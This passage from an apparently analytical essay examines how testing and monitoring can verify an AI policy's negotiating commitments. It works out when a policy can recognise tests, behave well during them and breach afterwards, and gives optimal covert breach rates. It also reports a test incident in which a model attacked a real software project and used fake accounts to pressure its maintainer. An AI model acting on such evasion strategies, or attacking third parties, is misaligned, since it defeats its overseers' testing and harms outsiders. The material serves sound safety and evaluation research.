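The proofs described so far need a precise claim and a fixed verification program. Nobody can write such a program for a question like "Does this contract give A a fair share?", so researchers have tried training a network to be the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study games in which a weaker verifier learns to question stronger but untrusted provers. They prove that a problem's valid proof systems correspond to approximate equilibria of a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first. Payoffs in that game depend on how the verifier does on its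 worst input, not on its average performance.

In their first experiment, small networks had to decide whether two graphs, each with about ten points and some lines between them, were the same apart from the labels on the points. The researchers limited the verifier so that it could not solve every case alone. When it could exchange several messages with one prover, it learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly. One simple strategy is to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers did not improve when the protocol allowed them no questions or when it involved two provers.

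The second experiment was closer to practical use. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, had to decide whether Python programs met their written specifications, with help from GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the two best protocols, which used one or two provers and several rounds of interaction, made the verifier around 11% more accurate than one trained alone.

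The researchers also ran the trained models ten times on each test program and measured the share of programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this share, and questioning two separate provers reduced it most. However, part of the gain in accuracy may have come from a problem in training, because the verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs. A change to the training method made that verifier much more accurate but had only a small effect on the accuracy of the other protocols. It also improved the worst-case results of every protocol. Both language models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would do.

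A trained verifier has a much weaker guarantee than a fixed one. Soundness in the sumcheck protocol is a theorem that covers every input and every prover, while in these experiments it is an error rate measured on inputs from one distribution, against the provers used in training. Hammond and Adam-Day show that good average performance on the training examples carries over to the worst case only under two further conditions. The worst error in the sample must be close to the worst error overall, and a verifier that does well on average must also do nearly as well as possible on the hardest examples. They note that these conditions don't always hold. They propose training against an adversary that picks the hardest inputs, but did not do so in the experiments.

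For A, a trained verifier is therefore another policy with a commitment, which is to reject every false claim that a contract is worth 40. B can train a new prover against a frozen copy of the verifier, much as adversaries were trained against KataGo. The original provers' training may even help B, because part of it teaches them to mislead the verifier.

Keeping the verifier and the policy private would make B's search harder. In a zero-knowledge interactive proof, the verifier learns only that the claim is true. An owner who could prove the floor this way would not have to give B a copy of the policy to search. Hammond and Adam-Day trained a version of their protocol meant to be zero-knowledge and found that provers tended to reveal less when the researchers rewarded secrecy more. This too was a measured tendency and lacks the guarantee of a mathematical zero-knowledge proof. Hammond and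 Adam-Day caution that their current methods do not guarantee safety.

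## What if the policy, or someone who can influence it, knows when testing ends?

Tests show how a policy acts on the inputs it receives during testing. Anyone who relies on the results later must assume that conditions have stayed the same. The rule of three holds only if later situations come from the testers' distribution, and the bound with M holds only if no situation becomes more than M times as likely as it was in testing. Even smoothing and proofs depend on the certified software staying in place. An interested party who knows when testing ends can wait until then to break these assumptions.

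Suppose A promises to accept any offer of 40 or more. B makes 10,000 such offers to a copy of the policy, sees no refusals and spends money relying on the promise. A's owner then adds a note to the policy's memory that makes it refuse nine offers in ten. The weights haven't changed, and B's tests correctly measured the breach rate without the note.

### Waiting for approval

Singh proves that no statistical test can prevent this if the adversary leaves the system alone until the testers approve it, knows when they do, and can still interfere afterwards, when nobody inspects the system or can withdraw the approval. Before approval, the testers see exactly what an honest system would produce, so they approve with the same probability. Let g be the chance that they wrongly withhold approval from an honest system, and let v and p be the violation rates with and without interference. Over H later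 uses, the adversary can cause an expected number of extra violations of at least

H(v − p)(1 − g)

With H = 40, v = 0.9, p = 0.225 and g = 0.05, interference would add about 26 violations (40 × 0.675 × 0.95) to the nine expected in 40 uses without it. If A's policy never breaks its promise without the note but breaks it 90% of the time with the note, and g is still 0.05, B can expect about 34 broken promises in 40 deals.

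The formula doesn't include the number of tests, so testers who run a million trials face the same 26 extra violations if they still approve 95% of honest systems. They can lower the figure by approving fewer systems, but even rejecting half of the honest ones only reduces it to 13.5. The test's guarantee remains correct because it only limits the chance of approving a system with a high violation rate during the test, and this system's rate isn't high then.

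Singh also tried this strategy on simulated robots and a simulated banking assistant. In one robot experiment, the system was approved after three clean trials, a lenient test that aimed only to rule out violation rates of 88% or more. In 34 of the 36 usable trials that followed, the robots received instructions that would bring them too close together. With the banking assistant, Singh continued each of 48 approved runs for four more tasks, once with interference and once without. The assistant broke a security rule in 96 of the 192 tasks with interference and in none of the 191 usable tasks without it.

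The testers could keep the date of approval secret. In a further experiment, the adversary was a language model whose only information about whether testing had ended was a hint before each task, and the hints were right 80% of the time. On average, it estimated a 7% chance that testing was over during the tests and a 74% chance afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations in the eight tasks after approval, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. An adversary who knew the date would have caused about four, at the rate in the previous experiment. Secrecy helped a good deal, but an adversary could still do damage by guessing from how much time had passed.

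### When tests and real use look the same

The policy itself may also act differently once testing ends, for example because its owner trained it to. Kovařík and colleagues examine this possibility in their paper on AI testing. Suppose a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no violation, uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be honest or to be one that would insert security flaws on purpose.

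If a dishonest assistant inserted flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, a clean record would reduce the odds of dishonesty from even to less than one in 20,000. But if the assistant recognises every test, it can behave well until the company starts using it, and a clean record leaves the odds even. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with software that detected emissions tests and temporarily cut pollution. This can also happen without anyone intending it. In an experiment the paper cites, researchers tried to keep digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking them at particular times, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly at all other times.

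Now suppose the assistant can't tell tests from real use. It then has a single breach probability q for both, and passes all the tests with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. If it gains only from breaches, its best choice is the q that maximises

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000q

The answer is a breach rate of q = 1/1,001. At that rate, the assistant has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it commits about ten breaches in 10,000 uses. The tests reveal most dishonest assistants and lead the rest to breach rarely instead of every time.

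Testing deters breaches more if the assistant also gains from honest use. Suppose an honest use is worth a fraction u of a breach. Raising q slightly from zero adds 1 − u per use for each unit of q, but the higher risk of failing one of N tests subtracts Nu. So breaching is worthwhile only if u is below 1/(N + 1), or about 0.1% with 1,000 tests.

The same reasoning applies to an owner who chooses the policy's breach rate. Suppose A's owner earns 40 from each promise the policy keeps, 55 from each one it breaks, and nothing if B walks away after a failed test. Then u is 40/55, or 73%, and a single test that the policy can't recognise is enough to make honesty the owner's best choice.

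Recognising even a few real inputs can undo this. Suppose 1% of real inputs contain something that no test could contain. An assistant that gains only from breaches then does best to behave whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested, and to breach only on that 1%. However many tests are run, it passes them all and still commits about 100 breaches in 10,000 real inputs.

It is less harmful if the assistant can recognise tests than if it can recognise real inputs. If it recognises 90% of the tests but can never be sure that an input is real, only about 100 of the 1,000 tests count. Its best breach rate when unsure is then about 1%. That again means about 100 breaches if it passes, but here running ten times as many tests would reduce the number to about ten. Testers should therefore worry more about real inputs that no test could imitate than about a few recognisable tests.

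Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking such simple models too literally. In the model, enough tests make the expected harm as small as one likes, but real systems may do harm that testers fail to notice.

### Agents that forget their tests

Tests discipline an agent in this way only if it doesn't remember taking them. Otherwise, it could count them and know when testing had ended. Game theorists call this forgetting imperfect recall. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, showed that someone who commits to a testing plan and hides from an AI system whether a task is real can both screen out systems with conflicting aims and discipline their behaviour.

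Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give a small example. An agent earns 10 if it misbehaves in real use and 1 if it behaves. The tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. An agent that misbehaves in a test earns nothing. If the agent behaves with probability x each time, it earns on average

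(0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x²)(10 − 9x)

The first bracket is the chance of reaching real use, and the second is what the agent earns there. The agent does best when x is about 55%. It then reaches real use 48% of the time and misbehaves there in 22% of all cases. If it could recognise the tests, it would pass them all and misbehave in real use every time. If nine tests always took place, the agent would do best by behaving well throughout.

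When there are several types of task, an agent may behave well in one because it hopes to misbehave in another. A's policy might keep its promise in every small deal to reach a large deal worth breaking. This makes the best strategy much harder to work out. An exact solver could handle only small versions of these games. Tewolde and colleagues' faster methods found strategies for a game with about 4 million positions in minutes, but without a guarantee that they were the best.

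An agent that sees the result of a test can also infer that it is no longer in one. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two agents who watch a simulation of themselves playing a Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it. This doesn't help them cooperate, because agents who have watched the simulation know that their own choice is real. But if the simulated agents usually watch a simulation too, and so on at each level, no agent can tell which level it is on. Cooperation then becomes possible, as in an indefinitely repeated game.

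### What a frozen copy can recognise

Disclosure gives B a copy of the policy that B can easily make forget earlier runs. A frozen policy has no memory beyond what its input contains, so B can start every run with the same memory. Given identical inputs, the copy and the original have the same probability of taking each action, so the policy can distinguish a test from real use only by something in the input.

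If B can see the whole input just before the policy acts, B can test the policy on that exact input. A neutral server could lock the offer, history, memory, documents and time, run the policy 100 times, and pick one run at random as the one that counts. The owner's late note would be part of the locked input, so B would see the refusals and could withdraw the offer. This defeats the adversary in Singh's proof, as long as nobody can change the input after the server locks it.

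However, B may have to spend money months before the real input exists, so it has to test the policy on invented inputs. Real inputs may contain evidence that is hard or impossible to fake, such as live market prices, a year of correspondence, or a bank's digitally signed confirmation that B has paid. An owner could train the policy to refuse only when that signature is present, and no tester could forge it.

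Kovarik and colleagues argue that a test can in principle be indistinguishable from the real situation, because an AI agent receives only a stream of bits and testers can supply the same bits. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each submit a program that decides how much to donate, and a trusted third party runs both. The programs exchange nothing with the outside world, so they can't tell which run is real. If they had to send the money from their owners' bank accounts, the third party would need convincing replicas of the banks' online systems to test them. Kovarik and colleagues suggest asking whether some agent is advanced enough for a task but simple enough to simulate.

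A's policy can be such an agent if a separate program converts every offer into a standard form, as described earlier. A policy that receives only "A's share: 40" has no information to distinguish a test from a real offer. The program that fills in the form still receives the original message, so B would have to test that program separately.

The offer itself can also be a clue that the policy is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes earlier research that separates recognition caused by an unrealistic environment from recognition caused by the task. If everyone believes A's floor, hardly anyone offers 30, and nearly every such offer the policy sees is a test. This may strengthen the floor, because a policy that rejects 30 only when it suspects a test would also reject a real offer of 30, unless something else showed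 that the offer was real.

### Models that recognise tests

Current language models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tests this by asking models to classify 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, a simple detector could use the model's internal activations to separate test prompts from real ones. Given one prompt of each type, the detector would pick out the test more than 70% of the time.

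Replaying real conversations makes tests much harder to recognise. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a new model write another. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On three measures, GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be tests at most 2.6 times as often as real ones. B could replay A's past negotiations in the same way, but few of them would contain an offer of 30, and one that B added might look out of place.

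Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, though no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 test runs.

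Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, the model continued the attack in every run they observed, although when they asked it separately, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person. B therefore shouldn't accept a policy's description of what it would do as a substitute for running the policy.

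Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted a full attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, while the later Claude Opus 5 did so in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or just recognise the test. Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, yet it attempted a full attack in 32% of runs.

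The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. If A's policy accepts an offer of 30, that shows it doesn't always keep its floor, even if it recognised the test. But if it did recognise the test, a clean record is weaker evidence that it will keep the floor once testing ends.

### Watching after approval

B can limit the damage from changed behaviour if it keeps watching the policy and can stop relying on it. Suppose B plans 100 deals with A, and an honest policy has a 1% chance of breaking its promise by mistake in each deal. If B withdrew after the first breach, it would end 63% of honest relationships early. If it waited for the fourth breach, it would end only 1.8% of them early, and a dishonest owner could break at most four promises instead of about 90.

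Singh uses a more general rule, which reverses the betting method described earlier. The monitor bets that violations will be more frequent than the tester tolerates, and stops the system once the monitor's money has grown by a chosen factor. If that factor is 20, a system that stays within the tolerated rate has at most a 5% chance of being stopped. The monitor spreads its bets over many possible violation rates, because an adversary could stay just below the level that a single bet would detect. The number of violations above the tolerated rate can then grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number of uses, even if the adversary can see how much money the monitor has.

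In an experiment with 48 runs of 24 tasks each, this monitor reduced the average number of violations per run from 12.00 to 3.81. It stopped 45 of these runs, and none of another 48 runs without interference. But the average number of tasks carried out per run also fell, from 24.00 to 12.21. Halving the tasks would alone have cut violations to about six per run. The rest of the reduction came from the violation rate per task falling from 50% to 31%.

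Monitoring works best when B can see each breach quickly, no single breach is disastrous, and B can take its business elsewhere. B still suffers the harm from any breaches that occur before it withdraws.

A monitor can learn almost nothing about a threat meant to be carried out once. If B offers 30 in a single large deal and A's policy accepts, A learns of the breach only after losing the money. If the threat deters B, the monitor sees no low offers, as with past dealings. A business that makes many deals could mix secret test offers of 30 with the real ones, but this doesn't help if there will be only one real offer.

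The two sides can sometimes turn one large promise into repeated dealings. If B pays in ten instalments and stops as soon as A fails to deliver its part, B risks only a tenth of the money at a time. A threat to report B to a regulator can't be split up this way, because one report does all the damage.
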